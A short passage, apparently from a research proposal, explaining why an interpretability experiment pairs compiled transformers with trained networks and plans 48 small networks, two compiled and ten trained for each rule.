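The trained networks are essential because, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, results on compiled transformers don't necessarily generalise to real ones. Compiled transformers also can't produce probabilities for the next word, so only the trained networks could test measures that rely on those probabilities. The main experiment would need only 48 small networks, with two compiled and ten trained for each rule.
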